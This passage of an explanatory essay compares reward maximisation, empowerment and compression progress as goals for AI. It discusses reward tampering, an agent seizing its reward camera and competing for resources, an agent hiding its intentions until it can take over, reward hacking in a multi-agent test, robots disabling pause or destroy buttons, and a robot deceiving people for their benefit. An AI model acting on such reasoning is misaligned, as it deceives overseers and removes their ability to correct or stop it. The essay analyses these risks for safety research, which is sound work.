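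*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains these results by comparing reward to a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and doubling every reward leaves an agent's preferences unchanged. Rewards and the rule for adding them up are like words and grammar, and the preferences they produce are their meaning. The paper states the 2021 theorem too strongly, as if every finite environment contained a task that no reward can express, which is false when only one policy is possible. But the comparison is helpful because it shows that the theorems concern what designers can write down once they know their preferences, even if those preferences are terrible.

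The theorem of Bowling and colleagues also deals with preferences about what someone observes, either the agent or, in a second version, its designer. Two worlds that look the same to that observer therefore get the same score, even if people in one of them are suffering out of sight.

### AIXI and the link with intelligence

Hutter's AIXI is the most exact account of what maximising reward would involve without limits on computing power. At step k, it chooses its action by the rule

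aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) ... max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + ... + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

The last sum runs over computer programs q, each a complete theory of the environment, including how it produces reward. A percept e consists of an observation and a reward r. A program counts only if, given the agent's actions, it outputs exactly the percepts the agent has received so far, followed by the future percepts under consideration. Each additional bit in a program halves its weight, so simpler theories count for more.

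The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the final step m. The rule alternates between averaging over percepts, which the agent cannot choose, and taking the best action. The "arg max" at the front means that AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit its experience, one of 100 bits and one of 102 bits. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. According to the shorter program, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. According to the longer one, going left gives 0 and going right gives 3. The expected reward is 0.8 for going left and 0.6 for going right, so AIXI goes left.

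AIXI also explores without any special instruction, because information can lead to more reward later. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as optimal in the sense that no agent earns a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, when simpler environments get more weight. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average as a measure of intelligence.

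By that measure AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent, but this gives *Reward is enough* only limited support, because the measure already defines intelligence as success in getting reward. An agent would plausibly need almost every useful ability to earn high reward in enough different environments. Whether training for reward will produce those abilities in practice is an empirical question, and reward may not be necessary to produce them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that today's leading systems get their main initial training by predicting the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning is still important.

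*Value Under Ignorance* extends AIXI to other utility functions partly for safety, since AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose. The extension also makes explicit a choice that is implicit in the usual formula. When a program stops producing output, the formula sets all later rewards to zero, as if the agent had died.

In one example, an agent can earn 1 per step safely, or 2 per step with a 50% chance that everything ends before it collects the reward. The first reward is weighted by one half, and each later reward by half the weight of the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If we subtract 3 from every reward, the safe action earns −2 and the risky one −1. Always playing safe is then worth −2 and always taking the risk is worth −1/3, so the agent takes the risk. Whether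 the agent avoids death or seeks it therefore depends on where the designers set zero on the reward scale. With a more general utility function, designers have to decide explicitly how much a history that ends is worth.

### Would an advanced agent take control of its reward?

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent used a delusion box when it had one. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would create such an opportunity for itself. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how well the world is going. A camera reads this number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The argument has five steps:

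1. The agent forms theories about where reward comes from. It might depend on the number on the box, or on the number that the camera sees.
2. Both theories fit all the agent's experience, because nothing has yet come between the box and the camera.
3. The agent tests them by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera.
4. The reward rises to 1, which rules out the theory about the box. No observation can rule out the theory about the camera, because every reward arrives through it.
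5. The agent arranges for the camera to see a 1 for as long as possible.

The test is worthwhile even for an agent that doubts the camera theory. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it gives the camera theory a 10% probability. If the theory is right, the agent will gain 0.4 on every later step, so the test has an expected gain of about 40. If the theory is wrong, the agent loses at most one step's reward.

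Four assumptions support the conclusion that the agent will intervene if it can:

- It is at least as good as people at thinking of theories about its environment.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the theory its designers intended.
- A test that separates the two theories is cheap.

Two more assumptions lead from intervention to catastrophe. An agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument could rule out, and a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest it is possible to win. According to a version of the argument for general readers in Startup Daily, the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, because it can always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and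 interfering humans.

Using many different cameras during training may not bias the agent towards the theory that reward depends on the box. The variety is meant to make that theory the simplest, but all the cameras send their readings to the same place, and the agent may conclude that reward depends on what arrives there. More data of this kind can't show whether reward depends on the readings or on what they report. The bias would have to come from the agent's design, and nobody has shown how to build it in reliably.

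Another objection is that an agent can learn how the world works without having to infer its goal. A chess engine, for example, doesn't have to infer what counts as a win, because its programmers wrote the definition into it. This is a good objection for agents that don't use reward as evidence about what they should pursue, but it doesn't apply to an agent that learns what success means from its rewards and then pursues success, even if it has some other ultimate reason for doing so. If Turner is right, ordinary training may produce few agents of this sort. That would be a reason to doubt that reward will become their goal, but it wouldn't show that reward is a safe goal.

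The conclusion about energy is less secure than the one about the camera. An agent that is already 99.9% certain to keep its reward has no reason to start a fight it has a 1% chance of losing. It would fight only if it was almost sure to win, or if people were likely to switch it off anyway. The argument therefore applies to agents far more capable than the people who might stop them, and much less to agents near the human level.

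Cohen and colleagues discuss several kinds of agent that might avoid the problem, including agents that care only about the near future, agents that imitate people, quantilizers, and agents that infer what people want from their behaviour, but they have concerns about each. None of these agents maximises long-run reward.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about an agent that never tests the theories during training. Such an agent might learn enough about computers to see that every time it succeeded, a high number was written to a particular location in memory. If it could write that number itself, it could earn the maximum reward at every step, even when it could not do what people asked. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a grizzly bear that does tricks for fish as a cub, then realises as an adult that it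 can take the fish from the trainer's hands.

The agent would also want to control its electricity supply and spare parts, since people might notice and switch it off. It would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking over. Good behaviour before then would be weak evidence about its goal. The agent might pursue ordinary rewards only to avoid suspicion, because those rewards would be tiny compared with what it could get later.

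The comparison with the bear assumes part of what is in dispute. A bear wants fish before anyone trains it, whereas a neural network doesn't want a number in memory before training and may not want one afterwards. But the reasoning is strong for an agent that does maximise reward. Bengio and colleagues describe tampering both as a kind of goal misgeneralisation and as the only correct way for such an agent to generalise. Both descriptions are accurate, because tampering achieves the goal the designers wrote but isn't what they intended.

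*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can tamper with its reward. It can rewrite the program that calculates the reward, or influence the human feedback that trains the program. People can easily see that both would increase reward, so a future system presumably could too. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose a design that removes the reason to rewrite the program. The agent scores every plan with its current reward function, so it declines to replace that function for the same reason the realistic chess-playing agent does. However, it can still benefit from giving that function false inputs, as the floor robot did with tape.

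### Rewards grounded in the world

In a 2025 essay about learning from experience, Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn over long periods from the results of their own actions, instead of relying mainly on human data. Today, human raters often judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton would rather use rewards grounded in what happens next. A rater can say whether a cake recipe looks good, but a grounded reward would depend on whether people enjoyed the cake.

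Users would guide the choice of rewards. For someone who wants to get fitter, an agent's reward might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps, while the reward for an agent that teaches Spanish might be based on exam results. A neural network would choose and combine these signals, and the user's feedback would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton suggest that people could correct a bad reward in this way before it did much harm. In their example, if an agent was making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

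An agent rewarded for plausible recipes has no incentive to make sure they work. Grounded rewards would fix this by rewarding the agent for the results. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a commentary on the proposal, agrees that experiments and treatments can reveal errors that imitation can't, but objects that people also learn a great deal from one another through language.

For safety, though, a measurement taken from the world is still a proxy for what the user wants. An agent rewarded for heart rate, sleep and steps could neglect everything else in the user's life, or raise the step count by putting the fitness tracker on a dog. The proposal relies on the user's feedback to prevent this, but a capable agent can influence that feedback. An agent that maximises whatever reward it receives will favour changes that make reward easier to get and try to prevent changes that make it harder.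 People can correct the paperclip agent only if they notice the problem while they can still overrule the agent.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns as brains do, similarly argued in a 2025 reply that the proposal leaves the technical problem of alignment unsolved, because an agent that wants signs of a satisfied user could get them by deceiving, drugging or threatening the user. Correcting such behaviour whenever it appears may teach the agent to avoid getting caught. Byrnes does not think learning from reward always leads to ruthlessness, since human brains also learn from something like reward and most people grow up to care about others. But nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that makes a machine care about others, and Silver and Sutton do not supply one.

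This reply seems right about very capable agents. Frequent correction may work well for a limited agent that users can easily switch off, as it does for much ordinary software. But Silver and Sutton expect their agents to surpass people in many areas, so their safety argument has to cover very capable agents too.

### What do cheating rates show?

Current models sometimes pursue a score at the expense of the task, as in the chess experiment that Maier and colleagues cite. How often they do this seems to depend heavily on the model.

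*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured reward hacking by agents that submitted jobs to a shared computing cluster, in a test environment designed to allow misconduct. Some agents cheated by altering another agent's jobs or sending messages that appeared to come from the system. Across 1,000 agents, one model accounted for most of the reward hacking.

Developers train most leading models partly with reinforcement learning, so a large difference in how often these models cheat suggests that such training does not always lead to frequent cheating. Results from a single environment are limited evidence, since a model that behaved well there might cheat on other tasks.

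As in the chess experiment, cheating does not show whether a model has reward as its goal. The model usually receives no reward once training is over, and it may be repeating a habit that training strengthened. A better test, based on Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, would be to offer a model reward for something that does not look like success at any task and see whether it gives up real success to get the reward.

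A low cheating rate does not prove that an agent is honest. The agent that Bengio and colleagues describe would behave well whenever it thought that cheating would expose it, so counting cheating attempts could not distinguish it from an honest agent.

### Verdicts on reward maximisation

- **Robustness to optimisation:** poor. An agent with enough power gets the most reward by controlling the signal, after which further optimisation only protects that control. Weak agents often do useful work for reward because they have no better way to get it.
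- **Fit with considered judgements:** poor. The goal ranks highest a future in which the signal stays at its maximum, and hardly anyone values that for its own sake. Reward can express many better goals, but designers have to find them first.
- **Corrigibility:** poor. Shutdown ends the supply of reward, so the agent avoids shutdown when it expects rewards above zero and may seek it when it expects rewards below zero. Nayebi's result on single reward streams points the same way for agents that can rewire their reward.
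- **Stable reference:** poor, although the signal itself is easy to identify. A new theory of physics need not change what counts as reward, but the goal is reliably about an input instead of the state of the world that people care about.
- **Trainability:** mixed. Reward is easy to use as a training objective, and it works well for many narrow tasks. Researchers still disagree about whether the resulting networks pursue reward, and cheating rates do not settle the matter.

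## How well does empowerment meet the criteria?

A reward maximiser tends to seek control over the world because control helps it secure its reward. Empowerment makes control itself the goal. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, wanted a utility function that designers would not have to rewrite for every new task. They noticed that animals and people often seek situations with more options. In a second paper that year, they gave the example of a person with more money, who has more opportunities whatever they want to do. Their measure is

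empowerment = the maximum over p(a) of I(a; s′)

Here a is the agent's next action or sequence of actions, s′ is the state of the world afterwards, and p(a) is a way of choosing actions at random. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. Communications engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information a noisy line can carry.

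Suppose an agent stands in a hall with four doors that always open. If it picks one at random, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about which room it will enter. Knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty, so the agent's empowerment is 2 bits.

Suppose the agent has only a switch that turns a lamp on or off, and the switch does the opposite of what the agent chose one time in ten. Before the agent chooses, the lamp's state is uncertain by 1 bit. Knowing the choice still leaves −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the agent's empowerment is about 0.53 bits. If the switch did the opposite half the time, the agent's empowerment would be zero.

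An AI could use this formula to increase its own empowerment or that of people, and the two goals need separate assessments.

### An AI that empowers itself

In simple simulated worlds, agents that maximise their own empowerment behave quite sensibly. They move to the centres of mazes, use keys and escape predators. But an agent that people are about to switch off has almost no empowerment, so a capable agent with this goal would have a strong reason to prevent shutdown. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) warns that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent.

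Most arguments about power-seeking treat power as a means. The best-known theorem, from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021), is that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. For example, suppose an agent can take a left corridor to one room or a right corridor to three, and can never leave a room once it enters. If each room's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the best room is on the right three times out of four.

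This theorem counts reward functions but does not show which ones designers or training will produce. A designer who wants the agent in the left-hand room can easily write a reward that sends it there.

A self-empowering agent always goes right, and it also behaves differently from a reward maximiser once it gets there. A reward maximiser enters the best room, giving up its other options. A self-empowering agent stays in the corridor for ever, because there it has 2 bits of empowerment, from being able to enter any of the three rooms or stay where it is, and inside a room it would have none.

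Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that AIXI seeks power in both ways. They study Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan, and relate part of its objective to an approximation of empowerment:

variational empowerment = mutual information between actions and futures − gap

The gap measures how far the agent's predictions of its own actions are from the best actions. It shrinks to zero as the agent learns, so Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideal reward maximiser also maximises empowerment. This conclusion seems too strong, because closing the gap makes the left-hand side an accurate estimate of the mutual information without necessarily increasing it. AIXI would still give up nearly all its options for a large enough reward.

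Empowerment may also conflict with learning from people. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) reports a proof by Abel that no agent can maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity, which is roughly how much the world influences the agent. Human correction is one such influence, so an agent that maximised its empowerment might become harder to correct.

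### An AI that empowers people

In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed human empowerment as a replacement for Asimov's laws of robotics. The robot would try to increase the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states that follow.

Jacob Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an AI could serve people without knowing their final goals, by increasing their ability to pursue whatever those goals turn out to be. People want different things in the long run, but nearly all of them can pursue their goals better with more health, wealth and knowledge. Cannell also argues that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change, so building them into an AI permanently could be disastrous.

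Empowerment has a clear advantage over Hibbard's goal because a dead person has no empowerment, whereas a smile maximiser might have no reason to keep people alive. However, the convergence that Cannell relies on applies mainly to the early part of a plan. For example, someone saving for a boat and someone saving for a child's education need the same thing only until they spend the money. Convergence also makes a dangerous AI harder to recognise. Cannell acknowledges that people could not distinguish a selfish AI from an altruistic one by its words and actions alone.

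Channel capacity is also a poor measure of the power people care about. The original version of empowerment measured an agent's influence on its own later observations. Cannell points out that a command that repeats whatever the agent types would nearly maximise this influence in a world made of text, and that a mirror would have much the same effect in a three-dimensional world.

Measuring influence on the state of the world is better, but this measure still counts every distinguishable difference equally. Suppose a prisoner can type any 100 characters from an alphabet of 32. Each character carries 5 bits, which gives the prisoner 500 bits of influence over the text. A free person with no keyboard who can choose among 1,024 careers has only 10 bits. A powerful maximiser of channel capacity might therefore provide keyboards instead of freedom if the two competed for the same resources.

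The formula also doesn't account for whether anyone could find the right action. In Cannell's example, sending a certain sequence of characters over the internet today would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity counts that money as already within your reach.

### Power as the ability to reach goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) starts from goals instead. A goal is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. For each possible goal, the robot uses a model of how a person with that goal would behave to calculate how well they would do. It does not try to learn which goals people actually have.

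For each goal, the person's capability C is 1 if they have already reached it. Otherwise it is the expected capability at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. C is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, reduced for delay. The person's power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum covers all possible goals and ζ (zeta) is the reliability preference. Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from conditions that they think a measure of power should meet:

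- **Neutrality and independence:** only the attainability of the goals matters, not which goals they are, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which gives more power. If unreachable goals also add nothing, power must depend on a sum with one term per goal.
- **Reliability:** moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so each term must rise more and more steeply with C.
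- **Delay:** making every goal equally slower to reach does not change which situation gives more power. Each term must then be proportional to C^ζ, with ζ greater than 1.
- **Additivity:** a person's powers in two unconnected parts of life add up, which requires the logarithm.

The suggested value is ζ = 2. If we ignore the discount, four reliable doors still give 2 bits, and the faulty switch gives log₂ (2 × 0.9²) ≈ 0.70 bits. An earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, which have four possible outcomes between them. With ζ = 2, the certain outcomes give log₂ 2 = 1 bit and the coin tosses give log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

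The robot also has to combine the power of different people. Heitzig and Potham require that everyone counts in the same way, that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, and that adding an all-powerful person makes no difference. With a few further conditions, these lead to

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

where the sum covers all people and ξ (xi) measures aversion to inequality. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 2 bits each, so that P = 1. If one bit moves from one person to the other, leaving them with 3 and 1, P falls to 0.68. If one person simply loses a bit, no finite increase in the other's power can bring P back to 1. With ξ = 3, taking one person's last bit outweighs any gain to seven others who start with 1 bit each.

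This protects the weak, but it also means that adding anyone with finite power lowers P. A third person with 2 bits, for example, would lower it from 1 to 0.42. Even giving everyone more power while adding people who have some power can lower P, which violates a counterpart of dominance addition. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise on a large scale but leave them open.

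The measure aggregates power over time and uncertainty so that steady and certain power scores higher. The robot then pursues a high score by soft maximisation, because the measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power.

### What would such a robot do?

Heitzig and Potham work through several simple situations. In one, a robot chooses how many options to offer a person who wants one particular outcome but sometimes picks the wrong one. If the person's rationality is β, they pick the right option from a menu of k with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). A longer menu makes more goals possible but each goal less certain. The best length is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1), or roughly six options when β and ζ are both 2:

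| Options offered | Chance of picking the one they want | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |

A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer as many options as possible. Offering six is more sensible, but the person still chooses wrongly 40% of the time. Someone who wanted one of the first two options would be better off with a shorter menu. The robot can't identify such cases because its objective leaves out people's goals.

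Another robot has to decide whether to ask for confirmation before it obeys. The person wants either A or B and has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer each time. If the answers differ, they start again. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the person's capability is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it asks for one. This assumes that the robot cares only about the person's present power. A robot that also cares about their later power has a further reason to delay carrying out irreversible orders, because the person can change their mind in the meantime.

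The robot would also make binding commitments when it could, because people can plan better if they know how it will respond.

In the least reassuring example, the robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. Suppose the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. A working pause button adds 1 bit, because the person can then choose whether the robot runs. In Heitzig and Potham's simulation, which gave the robot a discount factor of 0.99, the robot left the pause button working only if its chance of being paused at each step was below about 1 in 11. Above that threshold, the expected loss of the robot's help outweighed the extra bit.

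Destruction is permanent, so the robot usually disables the destroy button. Under the approximation for large amounts of power, it would leave the button working only if the chance of someone pressing it was below about 1 in 1,000 per step.

So the robot lets people keep the buttons only if it expects that they will hardly ever use one. People are most likely to want to stop a robot that is doing harm, but a robot that overestimates its own usefulness will be especially reluctant to let them. Heitzig and Potham call such an agent corrigible, which is reasonable when it comes to following orders and accepting rare pauses. But the agent fails Soares and colleagues' requirement that it not try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button.

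They also suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will become corrupted and start minimising human power. This might give it a reason to keep the destroy button working, but they do not analyse that case.

### Are options what people want?

People mostly want options for what they can do with them. The three-state model in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* seems to apply to empowerment, though the paper does not discuss it. For example, someone's ordinary life might be worth 0 a month. About once every 100 months, they get a chance to save money, which reduces their comfort by 1 for a month and pays for a journey worth 20. Each cycle takes about 102 months and is worth 19, for an average of about 0.19 a month.

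Suppose an AI manages this person's affairs and gives a month of holding savings a score of 1 instead of −1. Taking the journey whenever possible scores about 0.21 a month, but keeping the savings forever scores 1 a month. The AI therefore never pays for the journey, and the person scores −1 every month, the worst possible average. An empowerment goal goes even further in treating means as ends, because it values the savings only for the options they provide and gives no separate credit for enjoying the journey.

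Trained agents have made similar mistakes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent had to use a ladder to get a key. Its learned reward gave it credit for progress, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Cannell describes an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to maximise another agent's choices. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it let the other agent go through a narrow tunnel to a high reward. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the way because the other agent would have had fewer choices inside the tunnel.

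Heitzig and Potham's proposed measure gives full credit for a goal the person has already reached. But someone who has reached the one thing they wanted and can reach nothing else still has a power of log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

People may even want fewer options. A gambler might ask a casino to ban him, and people often marry partly to rule out alternatives. The robot might support the ban if it predicted that gambling would ruin his chances of reaching his other goals. It would have less reason to support the marriage, because it does not know that the couple want to give up those alternatives. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals are likely and gives them more weight. This would bring their proposal closer to an assistance game, in which an AI tries to learn what a person wants.

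Without such weights, the result depends on how the designers list the goals. Suppose a list contains 1,000 shades of paint for someone's house and one entry for seeing an old friend, all fully attainable. Losing the chance to see the friend would reduce the person's power by only 0.0014 bits. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals might have many more variations than others, and offer an alternative that treats every state in the robot's model as a separate goal. But the 2025 version warned that treating single states as goals would work badly when the robot refined its model. If the robot began to distinguish more shades of paint in its model, paint would get more weight.

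### Who gains power, and how?

An AI that empowers only its user can reduce other people's power. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in small gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They estimated empowerment three steps ahead, using the mutual information for people's actual behaviour instead of its maximum over all possible behaviour.

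The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

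Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it. Others did not move a box that was trapping the bystander in a corner, because doing so would not have helped the user.

The last row is encouraging for empowerment, but perhaps for the wrong reason, since the goal gave no value to the bystander's freedom. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to stop it interfering with the user. The empowerment estimate assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the empowerment assistant already allowed for the bystander's movements and had less reason to freeze it.

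Yang and colleagues also tested adding the bystander's empowerment to the goal, in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new goal increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The aggregate that Heitzig and Potham propose also counts everyone, so it would face a similar trade-off.

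Counting everyone doesn't prevent manipulation. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make those people's goals harder to reach. For example, suppose the people who fish a lake will limit their catch only if they think their neighbours are doing so. A robot could tell each of them that the others are already holding back. If they all believed it, the fish would recover and everyone would have more options. The robot could deceive them without any malicious aim, because deception scored higher than honesty. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for differences between people's beliefs about how others will behave and its own predictions.

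The robot could also change people directly. Its score rises when people become better at choosing actions that achieve their goals, so it has an incentive to make them more rational. That might mean teaching them useful skills, but a much more powerful system could alter their brains. The robot might also gain power for itself by accident. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that shares its research findings with people, when only the robot can understand some of those findings.

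### Training a coding assistant

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write too much, and the programmer then has to find and fix a wrong assumption. The researchers wanted an assistant that writes the routine parts and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make.

The method cuts existing programs off at random points. A language model estimates the probability of the text that follows, and the assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. The assistant thus completes predictable text and leaves the less predictable choices to the programmer.

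Eighteen people tried both this assistant and an untrained model limited to short suggestions, and 78% said they would rather use this assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, versus 6.2% of the other model's, and deleted fewer characters from those they accepted. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other model. In a separate test with simulated programmers, the method increased the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a model trained in a more ordinary way.

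These results are good for a coding assistant but only indirect evidence about empowerment as a goal. The training measured predictability, which gives a rough upper bound on how much the programmer's next choice can affect the rest of the program. An unpredictable choice, such as what to name a variable, can still make no difference. The experiment also covered only competitive programming problems, where an assistant has little opportunity to gain power or manipulate anyone.

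Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested their measure on a large learning system. They plan another paper on how to estimate it when the robot's model of the world is too large for exact calculation.

### Verdicts on empowerment

- **Robustness to optimisation:** poor. A self-empowering agent has no reason to stop gaining control. Channel capacity for people can rise through trivial choices, and the goal-based measure can reward deception or changes to people's minds.
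- **Fit with considered judgements:** poor for an AI that empowers itself, mixed for one that empowers people. Most people value freedom and would welcome more of it, but they also value using it, and some of the best uses are permanent commitments.
- **Corrigibility:** poor for an AI that empowers itself, mixed for one that empowers people. The robot that Heitzig and Potham describe follows orders and accepts rare pauses, but usually disables its destroy button.
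- **Stable reference:** mixed. The agent has to identify people and their actions in its model of the world, and a person's score can change when the model divides the same world into finer states.
- **Trainability:** mixed. Agents in small gridworlds can train on estimates of empowerment, and a predictability proxy works well for code suggestions. Exact calculation is impractical in large environments, so a more general system would probably have to learn from a proxy too.

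## How well does compression progress meet the criteria?

Someone can have many options without learning from any of them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, has worked since 1990 on a drive that rewards learning. An agent with this drive earns reward whenever it finds a shorter way to describe what it has already seen.

### How the reward works

Compressing data means finding a shorter description from which a computer can rebuild it exactly. A million zeros take up a million bits stored one by one, but a program that prints them needs only a few dozen. Prediction also saves space, because a good code uses few bits for likely events. An event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an agent that expects the sun to rise with probability 0.999 needs only about 0.0014 bits to record that it did.

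Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, writes C(p, h) for the number of bits a compressor p needs to reproduce a history h, the full record of what the agent has observed and done. When the agent replaces an old compressor with a new one, it receives

reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

The agent has to test its old and new compressors on the same history. If it compared the size of yesterday's compressed file with today's, the bits added by new observations could hide what it had learned. It also has to keep all its data, because otherwise it could save the most bits by deleting the record.

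Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, stress that the description must include both the model and the data it leaves unexplained. Otherwise an agent could copy a random sequence into its model and count this as progress.

For example, an agent might record 1,000 times whether a light is on:

| What the agent watches | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
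|---|---|---|---|
| A room it already knows is always dark | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A light that flickers at random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A light with a weekly pattern it has not yet noticed | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |

An agent has nothing left to learn from a dark room and can't learn to predict a random light, so neither earns it any reward for compression progress. Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded prediction errors instead, so an agent could earn reward forever by watching a screen full of noise. He switched to rewarding improvement in prediction the following year.

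### From physics to jokes

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber uses this reward to explain much of science and culture. Newton's law of gravity can be written as a short piece of code that saves bits on every record of a falling apple. Einstein's theory saves more by explaining cases where Newton's predictions fail. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving of this kind a discovery.

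The same reasoning applies to choosing which song to play next. A song the listener has just heard ten times has no new patterns to find, while one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality seems too random to learn. The listener should choose something in between, which will also become boring in time. A comedian combines familiar ideas so that the audience notices something the ideas have in common, and the combination then takes fewer bits to describe than the separate ideas did.

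A related theory has some experimental support. Its measure of how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs predicted some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches did. But most of the evidence for compression progress itself consists of examples, and the theory excludes other pleasures, such as hearing a song associated with a first kiss.

Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that people also care what they are compressing, and find faces and relationships especially interesting. Looks adds that people are impatient in an inconsistent way. They value a reward r that is t steps away at roughly r / (1 + t), so they prefer 5 now to 8 at the next step, which is worth only 4 to them. Ten steps earlier, they value the same two rewards at about 0.45 and 0.67, so they prefer the 8. According to Looks,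 people therefore enjoy art most when it stops them from using up its surprises too quickly. Viewers in a cinema, for example, can't skip to the end.

### Did Schmidhuber propose it as the goal for AI?

In both papers, Schmidhuber divides an agent's reward into an external part, such as success at a task, and a curiosity part. Curiosity helps when external reward is rare, because what the agent learns may be useful later. He explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm.

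He seems to have gone further at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to Arbital, he proposed gain in compression of sensory data as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. Yudkowsky, who was there, gave a similar account in a 2016 talk transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. But both accounts come from critics, and the title of his Summit talk, listed on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page as "Compression progress: The algorithmic principle behind curiosity and creativity", suggests only an explanation of curiosity and creativity.

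Schmidhuber's answers in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* also fit poorly with the stronger claim. He thought attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly were doomed, because users would give their AIs many different goals. The survivors would then define in hindsight which values were good.

The formula becomes a complete goal if we set the external reward to zero, which is the case both papers concentrate on. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also propose using expected compression progress to let a self-improving system choose its own problems, without human filtering or a hand-made curriculum. Such a system would need a safe measure of what is interesting, since nobody would be checking its choices.

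### The encrypted stream

After the 2009 talk, Yudkowsky suggested a different way to earn the reward. The agent could build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of 1s and 0s with a random secret key and later reveals the key. Without the key, a well-encrypted stream looks like noise.

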